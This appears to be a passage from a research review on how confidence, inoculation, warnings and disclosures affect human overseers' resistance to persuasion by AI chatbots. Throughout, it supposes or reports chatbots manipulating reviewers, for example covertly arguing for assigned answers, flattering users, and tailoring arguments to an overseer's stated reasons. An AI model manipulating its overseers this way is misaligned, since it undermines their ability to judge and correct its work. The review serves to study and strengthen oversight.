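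*An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Clarkson, 2009) summarises three experiments that tested how attitude certainty affects persuasion. In one, participants read reviews of a new department store. The reviews were either consistent or mixed, to produce one-sided or ambivalent attitudes, and came from a source with high or low credibility, to produce high or low certainty. Participants then read a persuasive message about the store. Those who were more certain changed their attitudes less if they had started with one-sided attitudes, but more if they had started out ambivalent. An experiment with the same design, about a person instead of a store, gave the same result.

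Varying a source's credibility is an imperfect way to alter certainty, because people who hear from a credible source also have better evidence. A Bayesian would therefore resist more in the one-sided condition even if the feeling of certainty had no effect. But better evidence doesn't explain the reversal, because good evidence that a store has both strengths and weaknesses should be harder to overturn than poor evidence of the same thing. In the third experiment, the researchers instead used a task that made people think about confidence or doubt but gave them no evidence about the store. Certainty then made one-sided attitudes better predictors of whether people intended to shop there, and ambivalent attitudes worse predictors.

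Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, explain the pattern by noting that an ambivalent person has thoughts on both sides, and a recent conversation or news report can bring either side to mind. Feeling certain makes whichever thoughts come to mind seem valid, so the person's overall opinion follows them more closely.

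If this applies to factual questions, an overseer could be vulnerable to persuasion even when all her beliefs are true. She may be sure that a sunken rock displaces water and equally sure that the canoe floats higher without it. The first fact suggests that dropping the rock overboard raises the water level, and the second suggests that it lowers it. A chatbot that keeps her attention on the first fact may persuade her more easily because she is so sure of it. The department store experiments can't show whether this happens, since the participants had no calculation that could settle the question.

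Luttrell and colleagues also tested whether certainty and ambivalence interact outside the laboratory. In three earlier studies of students' attitudes toward organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, attitudes held with certainty had been more stable over time if they were one-sided and less stable if they were ambivalent. The new data came from a telephone survey of registered Florida voters, whose average age was about 60. Early in 1999, the voters said whether they were pro-choice or pro-life on abortion, and about four months later they answered again. A quarter of them changed their answer.

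The main analysis covered 368 voters. Among those with relatively unmixed views on abortion, each additional point of certainty on a five-point scale was associated with about 31% lower odds of changing their opinion. Among those with relatively mixed views, each point was associated with 13% higher odds, but this increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.33). The difference between the two groups was significant (*p* = 0.01). The survey therefore supports the claim that certainty stabilizes opinions less when people have mixed views, but not the stronger claim that it makes those opinions less stable. Luttrell and colleagues note that abortion opinions rarely change and that the survey recorded only broad categories, both of which would make a destabilizing effect hard to detect. The researchers also measured certainty rather than altering it, and nobody was trying to persuade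 these voters.

A strong attitude can be vulnerable even without ambivalence. *Attitude Strength* concludes that some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. One such technique may be matching the argument to the reasons behind the attitude. People usually hold an attitude more firmly if they see it as moral. But in an experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, people whose attitude to recycling had a moral basis were more persuaded by a moral argument against their view than by a practical one. A chatbot can ask an overseer for her reasons and then tailor its argument to them. Tormala and Rucker say that researchers still lack a coherent account of when certainty and the other predictors strengthen attitudes and when they weaken them.

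### Confidence in defending one's views

Being sure of an opinion is different from being sure you can defend it against attack. Albarracín and Mitchell (2004), in *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, call the latter defensive confidence. They measured it by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each of 12 statements described them, such as "I could stand by my ideas in front of anybody". Defensive confidence is related to the illusion of invulnerability, the mistaken belief that one is immune to persuasion, but people with high defensive confidence may really be good at arguing.

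Albarracín and Mitchell suspected that people with high defensive confidence would be more willing to read opposing arguments, and that this would sometimes change their minds. In three studies, psychology students rated their interest in reading texts for and against abortion (and, in one study, euthanasia). The table gives the correlation between students' support for the practice and their preference for the text in favour of it. A high correlation means students mostly preferred texts they already agreed with.

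| Study | Students | Low defensive confidence | High defensive confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 40 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Euthanasia (same students) | 40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Abortion, with defensive confidence altered | 75 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Abortion, with students reading the text they chose | 193 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Only the study with 75 students provides evidence about cause. The researchers randomly assigned the students to recall either a time when they felt sure they were right and that nothing could change their mind, or a time when they felt doubtful and easily swayed. Recalling confidence rather than doubt made students less inclined to stick to material they agreed with.

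In the largest study, students filled in the scale early in the semester. Later, they reported their attitude to abortion, received two texts with strong arguments on opposite sides, tore out the one they didn't want, read the other, and reported their attitude again. The correlation between the two reports was 0.70 among students with low defensive confidence but only 0.37 among those with high defensive confidence, whose attitudes had therefore shifted more. These correlations don't show the direction of the shifts. A further analysis suggested that the shifts came from the choice of text, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.055).

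When Albarracín and Mitchell then took into account which text each student had read, the result reversed. Students with low defensive confidence showed less resistance, ending up an average of 1.66 points closer to the opposing text. Confident students seem to have been better at resisting the arguments they read, but they also read more arguments that could change their minds.

Both results can hold at once. In a hypothetical example, 60% of confident people read the opposing text, and it persuades 20% of those who read it. Only 30% of doubtful people read it, but it persuades 35% of those who do. Overall, 12% of the confident people change their minds, compared with 10.5% of the doubtful ones. If everyone had to read the text, the figures would be 20% and 35%.

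Overseers are closer to the case where everybody has to read the material, because their job is to review the system's output. For them, defensive confidence may well be an advantage, although this rests on one supplementary analysis in which the researchers had not altered anyone's confidence. Overseers can still choose whether to ask a chatbot to explain itself and how long to argue with it. Those who enjoy a debate and expect to win may give a persistent system many more attempts to persuade them than those who say no and close the window.

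Other studies of what people choose to read partly agree. *Feeling validated versus being correct* (2009), a meta-analysis, found a moderate overall preference for agreeable information (about a third of a standard deviation). The Illinois News Bureau reported from this research that people with little confidence in their beliefs are less willing to look at opposing views. *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias* describes a randomised study with a representative German sample, in which people with low confidence also chose more blog posts that matched their existing views on treatments for depression. But *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags* cites evidence in both directions. How familiar the material was may explain part of the conflict. Tormala and Rucker describe experiments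 in which uncertain people were more selective than certain people when the information was unfamiliar.

In these studies, people may be avoiding a threat to something they care about. On questions of fact, low confidence seems to make people more curious. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review, describes a study in which French participants judged whether news headlines were true, and could then pay a small fee for information that confirmed or debunked each one. They wanted this information more when they were less confident, even though their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Tormala and Rucker report that people who feel certain usually process relevant information less carefully. An overseer who follows this pattern will check the answers she doubts and accept the ones she feels sure about, even when she is wrong.

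## Inoculation experiments

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire looked for beliefs that people were sure of but had never had to defend, so that he could attack them. He called these beliefs cultural truisms and found them mostly in matters of health. Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, reports that more than 75% of the students McGuire tested gave the top rating, 15 out of 15, to claims like these: people should brush their teeth after every meal, mental illness is not contagious, and everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early.

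On his scale, people rated a statement 1 to 3 if they thought it was definitely false, 7 to 9 if they were uncertain, and 13 to 15 if they thought it was definitely true. Because they were judging whether a factual statement was true, the scale comes closer to measuring confidence than most measures of attitude certainty do.

### Certain beliefs under attack

McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) prepared students to defend some of these beliefs, then attacked them two days later with a three-paragraph message. Supportive preparation consisted of reasons for the belief, while refutational preparation consisted of arguments against it, with an explanation of what was wrong with each. The attack used stronger versions of the same opposing arguments. These average ratings are from Vinson's account.

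| Preparation | Rating without an attack | Rating after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Supportive | 14.3 | 7.4 |
| Refutational | 13.9 | 10.3 |

After a single message, unprepared students moved from the edge of "definitely true" to the edge of "probably false". Supportive preparation made students more certain than any other treatment, but after the message their belief was not significantly stronger than that of students with no preparation. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. He and Papageorgis concluded that the strength of a belief is "a very poor indicator" of its resistance to strong counterarguments.

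The experiment shows that people can be very certain and still be easy to persuade. It doesn't show that certainty is useless, because nearly everyone was certain and there was no unsure group for comparison. *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (Foster, 1968) describes a small pilot study that compared strong and mild opinions. Psychology students wrote arguments against truisms and against more debatable statements, then rated the statements again. Those with strong opinions changed them less often than those with mild opinions, but moved further when they did. The rating scale may explain part of the larger shifts, since someone at one end of it has more room to move. The students also produced about as many arguments against the truisms as against the other statements, which casts some doubt on McGuire's view that people don't know what could be said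 against a truism.

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, then tested whether preparation also works against unfamiliar arguments. He told 168 students that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking for selecting government staff. They had five minutes to read each 600-word message and underline its most important clauses, which helped hide the persuasive purpose. One of the beliefs tested was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A refutational message might rebut the objections that routine check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The attack then either developed those objections or raised new ones, for example that check-ups encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment.

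| Preparation | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Students prepared only with refutations were the least sure of their beliefs before an attack. They were the best protected against arguments they had already seen refuted, but had no protection against new ones. A reviewer who has learned why the sunken rock is misleading in the canoe puzzle could likewise be unprotected if the chatbot changes its argument. Supportive arguments did little by themselves, but students who had both supportive arguments and refutations resisted new arguments much better.

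Preparation of this kind can protect a false belief as well as a true one. McGuire told the students afterwards that he had written the messages as propaganda, without much regard for the evidence. Doctors no longer recommend yearly chest X-rays for healthy people, so a student who believed in them for life because of the experiment would have missed a useful correction.

Later experiments suggest that supportive preparation performs poorly only when people have never heard the belief questioned. By 1978, toothbrushing was no longer a truism. Vinson's students gave it the top rating on only 20 of 80 scales. Vinson also describes an experiment by Pryor and Steinfatt in which supportive and refutational messages both completely protected strongly held beliefs. Pryor's explanation was that students had by then heard arguments on both sides and so already saw a reason to defend their beliefs.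 McGuire had predicted something similar for controversial issues.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 679 Dutch students, using the beliefs that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education is important. It kept only students who rated both beliefs at 10 or higher. Two to seven days later, an attack lowered the average rating by 2.22 points among students with no preparation, 2.40 among those with supportive preparation and 1.40 among those with refutational preparation. This matched the original pattern, but refutational preparation prevented only a little over a third of the fall. For the antibiotics belief alone, it was not significantly better than no preparation.

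### How preparation is supposed to work

McGuire assumed that people mostly protect their beliefs by avoiding opposing arguments. This keeps people certain but leaves them with no practice in answering objections. He compared such people to somebody raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but has no resistance to disease. In a later paper, he called their beliefs "overprotected".

Refutational preparation is supposed to fix this in three steps. First, the person sees an argument against her belief and realises that the belief could be attacked, a reaction researchers call threat. Threat then motivates her to find ways of defending the belief. Finally, she practises answering objections, either by following the refutation or by thinking of replies herself, so that she has answers ready for a stronger attack. The process has to reduce her complacency first, because she won't bother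 to prepare if she thinks nobody could reasonably disagree. This is also why McGuire expected supportive preparation to fail, since more reasons for brushing one's teeth only tell a complacent reader what already seems obvious to her.

Some of the experiments Vinson describes fit this account. McGuire and Papageorgis warned some students that their beliefs would come under attack. After the attack, the average rating was 11.67 among warned students and 10.93 among the others. The difference came entirely from students with supportive preparation, who would otherwise have had no reason to feel threatened. McGuire also found that refuting one set of arguments protected students better against a different set after two days than immediately. He thought students needed time to come up with their own replies.

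The evidence that people practise counterarguing is weaker. In an experiment with a week between preparation and attack, students who had read refutations wrote slightly more and slightly better arguments than unprepared students, but neither difference was statistically significant. They rated the attack's credibility at about 45 out of 70, compared with 54 among unprepared students. Students who had read refutations of arguments the attack didn't use also found it less credible. Refutations may therefore work partly by making objections in general seem less impressive. If so, they would also make an overseer more likely to dismiss a correct objection.

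Banas and Rains (2010) combined 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Refutational preparation was more effective than no preparation, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and more effective than supportive preparation, by about 0.2, based on the effect sizes that Fransen and colleagues quote from the analysis. Refuting different arguments worked as well as refuting the ones used in the attack, which is more encouraging than McGuire's result with new arguments. But greater threat did not significantly increase resistance, and the analysis found no sign that protection grew over time before fading, as McGuire's account predicts it should. The evidence that inoculation works is therefore stronger than the evidence for McGuire's explanation of it. The analysis left out his own experiments because he reported too few statistics, and only about half of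 the studies it covered included a supportive message for comparison.

### Inoculation against manipulation tactics

Refuting particular arguments in advance is of limited use in oversight, because someone has to know which wrong answer the AI will argue for and what is wrong with its case. A developer who knew that would have little need for a reviewer. Many newer programmes therefore teach people to recognise manipulation tactics that can appear in arguments on any subject, an approach often called prebunking.

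In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players take the role of a misinformation producer. Afterwards they rate tweets that use common misinformation techniques as less reliable. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about tactics such as emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. People who watched the videos became better at identifying manipulative content. Fransen and colleagues point out that this approach differs from McGuire's method, which strengthens a particular belief. They add that people may recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it.

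Training might also make a person more suspicious of everything. Suppose a reader believes 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. If training lowers both figures by 15 points, she makes fewer mistakes about false headlines but more about true ones. If it lowers only the second figure, she has become better at telling them apart, which researchers call discernment. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation improves discernment without making people distrustful in general. This is the best evidence that inoculation can do what an overseer needs, which is to reduce harmful updates without preventing beneficial ones. But judging a news item is easier than arguing with a chatbot, since the item can't respond to the reader's doubts.

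Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a less encouraging set of five studies, with 7,286 participants. Inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying such manipulation, but made them better at telling true content from false only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, which reminds people to think about whether content is true.

One possible explanation is that manipulation tactics are a weak sign of falsehood. Suppose a chatbot uses emotional language in 60% of its arguments for wrong answers and 50% of its arguments for right ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A reviewer who thought the chatbot had a 50% chance of being wrong should raise this to only 55% after noticing emotional language. Even if she recognized the tactic every time, her judgment would improve very little. She would still need to check the answer, which may be why the accuracy prompt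 helped.

### Whether certainty provides the protection

Inoculation does not seem to protect people by making them more certain, since the preparation that raised certainty most did not work best. In both of McGuire's experiments above, supportive preparation produced the highest ratings before an attack but gave little protection during it. In the replication by Fransen and colleagues, students with supportive preparation started higher but fell further, from 13.38 to 10.97, compared with 12.91 to 11.51 for those with refutational preparation.

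These ratings may overstate how certain the students were. Fransen and colleagues note that people find it hard to rate a belief without being influenced by what they have just read, even when asked to. A student who has read a page of praise for antibiotics might rate them highly without having become much more sure. The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on certainty reported after reading supportive material, but weaker evidence about the confidence of a reviewer who has worked through a problem herself.

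Vinson describes two experiments on reassurance. In one, by Anderson and McGuire (1965), reassuring students about their beliefs beforehand made supportive preparation less effective but did not weaken refutational preparation. In the other, McGuire combined refutational preparation with different amounts of reassurance and found that more reassurance led to more resistance. He hadn't expected this result, and to explain it he suggested that reassurance before a threat makes people less inclined to pay attention to a defence, whereas reassurance after a threat strengthens people who are already motivated to defend themselves. This is plausible, but he proposed it only after seeing the result. If he was right, telling reviewers that they are good at their job would be more useful after they have seen how they could be fooled than before.

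Inoculation can also raise confidence. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) found that playing *Bad News* made people more confident as well as more resistant to fake news. But players also learn about misinformation techniques, and that knowledge could account for both effects. Confidence may even result from resistance, since Tormala and Petty found that people became more certain when they thought they had resisted strong arguments. McGuire's reassurance experiment comes closest to testing whether confidence adds anything to inoculation, because he varied reassurance among students who had refutational preparation.

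### Tests in conversations with AI

Nearly all of this research used written messages, headlines or social media posts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran what they believe is the first controlled test of defences against manipulation during live AI conversations. Their 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip and to research a work presentation. At set points, the chatbot used manipulative tactics such as flattering the participant, favouring particular brands or pretending to have human experiences. Two of the five groups learned about these tactics beforehand, and one of those groups also had to respond to prompts about them.

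Neither form of prebunking significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. People with no preparation followed them 72% of the time. Of the four defences, only a simple warning at the moment of manipulation had a significant effect, lowering the rate to 54%. Participants could flag manipulative replies, but 80% never did, and the typical participant in every group flagged none. The briefing therefore doesn't seem to have taught people to recognise the tactics in conversation.

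The experiment, with about 30 people per group, was too small to rule out a useful benefit from prebunking. A simple comparison of two groups would need nearly 90 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average advantage Banas and Rains found for inoculation over no preparation. Participants were also choosing whether to follow advice, not defending an answer they had already reached, so the results can't show whether prebunking prevents harmful updates.

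Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that disclosing a chatbot's tactics greatly reduced its influence. However, the disclosures appeared during the conversation, so they were not inoculation in McGuire's sense.

Komissarov proposes teaching people about AI through a kind of inoculation. In his courses, students first see AI fail in low-stakes tasks, such as creative work, and then in tasks where mistakes matter more. He expects them to go from enthusiasm to disillusionment and then to trust that depends on the task. He likens merely telling students that chatbots invent facts to supportive preparation, and argues that students who have been fooled by an invented fact will be more resistant. The comparison is loose because supportive preparation gives people reasons for something they already believe, whereas telling students that chatbots invent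 facts is closer to a warning. Komissarov says the approach is untested for AI, and his evidence so far is informal observation of his own students.

In a test closer to oversight, a chatbot would talk reviewers out of a correct answer. The reviewers would then learn where its argument went wrong and discuss new questions with it. The chatbot would need to argue for the right answer on some of these questions, because reviewers who have just been fooled might also start rejecting its correct arguments.

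## Experiments on warnings and knowledge of persuasion

Inoculation by refutation works best when someone knows in advance which arguments an overseer will hear. Warning her takes less preparation, because she only needs to know that someone may be trying to change her mind. Researchers who study such warnings often draw on a theory from consumer research.

### The persuasion knowledge model

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' aims and tactics and use this knowledge to deal with them. In the model, when a person recognises that somebody is trying to persuade her, she interprets his actions differently. For example, a shop assistant's remark that a coat suits her seems like an honest opinion until she realises that he says it to everyone who tries on a coat. She then copes, which means responding in whatever way serves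 her own goals. She might argue with him, leave the shop, or buy the coat anyway because it is warm.

Coping therefore doesn't have to mean resisting. An overseer's goal is to approve good work and reject bad work, so if an AI system presses her to accept a correct answer, she copes best by accepting it.

Friestad and Wright distinguish what people know about persuasion from what they know about the persuader and the topic. An overseer's confidence can also differ across these three. A reviewer may be confident in her answer to the canoe puzzle, or confident that she would notice a chatbot trying to manipulate her. She may also doubt that the chatbot is honest, even if she isn't sure of her own answer.

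An overseer's confidence in her answer sets her starting odds, while doubt about the source reduces the weight she gives to what it says. Suppose she is 80% confident and a chatbot disagrees with her. If the chatbot honestly reports its own conclusions and is right 90% of the time, its disagreement, apart from the content of its arguments, has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should lower her confidence to 31%. If somebody tossed a coin to decide which answer it would argue for, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 80%. If she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, the ratio is about 2.3 and her confidence should fall to 63%. Doubt about the source can therefore stop her from changing her answer even though it doesn't raise her initial confidence. But she would discount an honest chatbot's correction by the same amount, so doubt can also lead her to keep a wrong answer.

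Research on marketing suggests that people who recognise persuasion usually become less favourable towards the persuader. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that persuasion knowledge mostly leads people to cope more actively and to think less well of what marketers do, although the findings vary considerably. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers and found that telling people content was sponsored worsened their opinion of the brand. We can't tell from either result whether people became better at judging the products.

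Whether a warning protects people depends partly on how they resist persuasion. Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, studied five ways of resisting a message: arguing against it, thinking of support for one's own view, disparaging the source, reacting with negative emotion, and asserting one's confidence. Only the first requires a person to examine what the message says. An overseer can tell herself that nothing could change her mind just as easily when she is wrong as when she is right.

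### The illusion of invulnerability

Many people think that manipulation works mainly on others. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues studied how this belief affects training against misleading advertisements. They taught students to check that any authority an advertisement relies on is real and is an expert on the product. A cardiologist recommending a blood pressure monitor would pass both checks, an actor in a white coat would fail the first, and a cardiologist recommending a car would fail the second.

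In the first experiment, the training made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and advertisements with legitimate ones more persuasive. In the second, the resistance extended to advertisements the students had not seen in training, lasted over time and appeared outside the laboratory.

The third experiment dealt with the students' belief that they were less open to manipulation than other people. Some students were only told they were vulnerable. Others first said how convincing they found an advertisement featuring a fake stockbroker, and were then told that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. Students who went through this demonstration resisted misleading advertisements the most, while telling students they were vulnerable had little effect.

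The researchers' explanation is that people don't use a defence they think they don't need. This is plausible, but the demonstration also had students judge an advertisement and then showed them their mistake. This practice could have produced some of the benefit, even if the students still thought they were hard to fool.

Trusting one's own resistance can also make a person easier to persuade, because she will take the absence of obvious manipulation as a sign of honesty. The reviewer in the earlier example is 80% confident in her answer and thinks there is a 50% chance that a coin toss decided the chatbot's answer. She might believe that she would notice signs of manipulation in 80% of such cases, and never in an honest chatbot. If she then noticed nothing, the chance that the chatbot was arguing for an assigned answer would drop, by her estimate, from 50% to 17%. Its disagreement would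 have a likelihood ratio of 5, so her confidence would fall below 50% and she would change her answer. But if she really notices only 20% of cases, the ratio should be 2.6, so her confidence should fall only to 61% and she should keep her answer.

Overseers who feel hard to fool may therefore benefit from seeing a case in which they were fooled, ideally one from their own work. Komissarov's courses on AI rely on a similar idea. The two tests taught by Sagarin and colleagues helped students reject bad appeals and accept good ones, because an endorsement's worth depends directly on whether the authority is genuine. That advantage would be hard to reproduce with chatbots, since their emotional language or flattery is a much weaker clue to whether an answer is wrong. The nearest equivalent may be to check whether a source the chatbot cites exists and supports the claim.

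### Disclosing a chatbot's intent

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this knowledge makes people harder to persuade (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

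The 1,500 participants, all adults in the UK, rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for two to six rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and then rated the policy again. The model argued for the policy with facts and evidence, under instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers chose 60 policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, so the shifts below are probably larger than for policies in general.

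| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A chat window with no label | 12.6 |
| AI label | A card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying "AI-generated content" | 13.1 |
| Intent disclosure | The same card and label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The first card identified the conversation partner as an AI chatbot. The second added, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would argue for. It also quoted the chatbot's instructions to keep its aim hidden. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the chat.

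After adjustment for initial opinions, the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). The AI label made almost no difference, and the data ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label added little to what people already knew. In the control group, which saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

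The people who learned of the chatbot's intent seem to have argued more. They rated their own counterarguing half a point higher on a seven-point scale, and 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot in their messages, compared with 7% to 8% in the other groups. They also felt colder towards it, though not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they did not avoid persuasion by leaving early. About a fifth of them could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who took it in.

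Some of this reduction may come from people underreporting how much their opinions changed. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change her opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. An overseer could be similarly reluctant to admit that an AI system had changed her mind, even when it had corrected a mistake of hers.

The researchers measured confidence before the conversation, and it averaged about 63 out of 100. They report no test of whether more confident people shifted less, or of whether the disclosure helped them more. People who were more opposed to the policy at the start argued back more and became angrier, but the disclosure's effect on these reactions did not depend significantly on their initial position. These results don't show whether confidence protects people, because a person can strongly oppose a policy without being sure that she is right.

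### A general warning about chatbots

A company can disclose what a chatbot is trying to do only if the company knows. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that a disclosure can mislead, since it depends on what the company reports. If an AI system argued for a wrong answer for reasons its developer had not discovered, the developer would have no instruction to disclose. A general warning can cover such cases.

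*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning in two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced. It added that they sometimes make honest mistakes but can also be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

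In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was an average of four opinion questions and a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some saw a specific warning, which added that the AI had instructions to persuade them to agree, or to disagree, with the question they were about to discuss.

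The chatbots argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale. Everyone had to complete at least three exchanges. The table shows how much less warned people moved towards the chatbot's side than people who saw no warning.

| Experiment | Warning | Reduction (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
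| Housing | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Political questions | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Political questions | General and specific | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Knowing which side the chatbot would take added no significant protection, although the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful difference. This is fairly good news for oversight, because nobody can usually tell a reviewer in advance which wrong answer an AI system will defend. Together with the British experiment, it suggests that people need to be told that a chatbot may have a motive, since they already know it is an AI.

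Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). They calculated the percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and averaged these percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Dividing the average reduction of 2.06 points by the average change of 8.42 points among people without a warning gives a reduction of only about a quarter. These averages weight the two experiments differently, so neither calculation is simply wrong, but the true reduction is less certain than the interval around 48% suggests.

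These results are more encouraging than those of Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who found that lessons about manipulation tactics did not significantly reduce how often people followed a chatbot's manipulative recommendations. But their experiment was much smaller, and its participants were not defending an opinion.

Orchinik and Rand don't break down the results of either experiment by how certain people were at the start, so it remains open whether a warning helps a confident overseer more than a hesitant one. Sagarin and colleagues' results suggest that a confident overseer may assume the warning is meant for other people, which is one reason it might help her less.

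### Arguing back less against AI

The warnings seem to work partly by making people argue. Without a warning, people may argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on this difference that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and tried to persuade participants of the opposite of their initial view.

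People who thought they were talking to an AI were persuaded more. They disagreed less openly, used fewer negations and words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino explains that arguing strengthens people's existing opinions by making them think of reasons for them. Someone defending evening exercise, for example, has to recall that it relieves stress or fits around work, and those reasons then help them resist the next message.

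People apparently argue less with AI because they don't expect to persuade it. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed. When the researchers tested this explanation by telling participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its relative advantage when it sent a single message that participants couldn't answer, as one would expect if the advantage came from how people reply.

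Other evidence on this point is mixed. The magazine Reason describes an experiment in which people who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who believed they were debating a human. But the participants had guessed what their opponent was, and some may have decided it was an AI because they had lost the argument and losing to a machine may be less embarrassing. By contrast, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which talking with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI.

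The results may disagree because the topics differed. Evidence can count against a conspiracy theory even if the listener never argues back, while a preference for evening exercise rests largely on reasons the person has to supply herself. If so, the effect may be smaller in oversight, where the question usually has a right answer. The failure of the AI label in the British experiment doesn't contradict Tomaino either, because the control group also knew they were talking to an AI.

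An overseer who says little to a chatbot may look careful when she is only listening, and she may not examine her own reasons for an answer. Asking her to state those reasons before she reads the chatbot's case might help. But an overseer whose answer is wrong can also think of reasons for it, and defending them would make her harder to correct.

### Better judgment or general resistance

Warnings made people harder to persuade in the British experiment and the two American ones, but none could show that people became more discerning, because the questions had no answers that the researchers could score and every chatbot was trying to persuade. A test of discernment would need questions with correct answers and some chatbots that argue for those answers, to see whether warned people still accept them.

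Using other AI models, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr extracted 12,681 factual claims from the chatbot's conversations in the British experiment and classified 95.7% of them as accurate. The disclosure therefore mostly reduced the influence of true statements. This may still have been reasonable, because a persuader can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. In the earlier example of a chatbot that searched ten facts and showed the two that looked bad, the correct discount removed almost four fifths of their weight, measured in log odds, so halving a known advocate's influence is not excessive by that standard.

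It would be excessive for an honest system. Suppose a warning halves the rates of both harmful and beneficial updates. It then halves the conversation's net effect on accuracy, whether that effect is good or bad. Take the reviewer from the first section, who starts out right 80% of the time, gives up 20% of her right answers and corrects 50% of her wrong ones. The conversation lowers her accuracy to 74% without a warning and to 77% with one, but she would have stayed at 80% without the conversation. A reviewer with the same rates who starts at 50% would rise to 65% without a warning, but only to 57.5% with one.

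If the warning instead halved harmful updates and reduced beneficial ones by only a tenth, the first reviewer would reach 81% and the second 67.5%. Both would then do better than they would without the warning or without the conversation.

The clearest evidence that training can work like this comes from Sagarin and colleagues, whose students became more receptive to legitimate authorities as well as less receptive to illegitimate ones. Orchinik and Rand offer weaker evidence. Their warnings lowered general trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, and they take this to mean that the protection was at least partly specific to political persuasion. But a person whose reported trust in AI has not changed can still dismiss a correct argument from a particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on discernment to future work and caution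 that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

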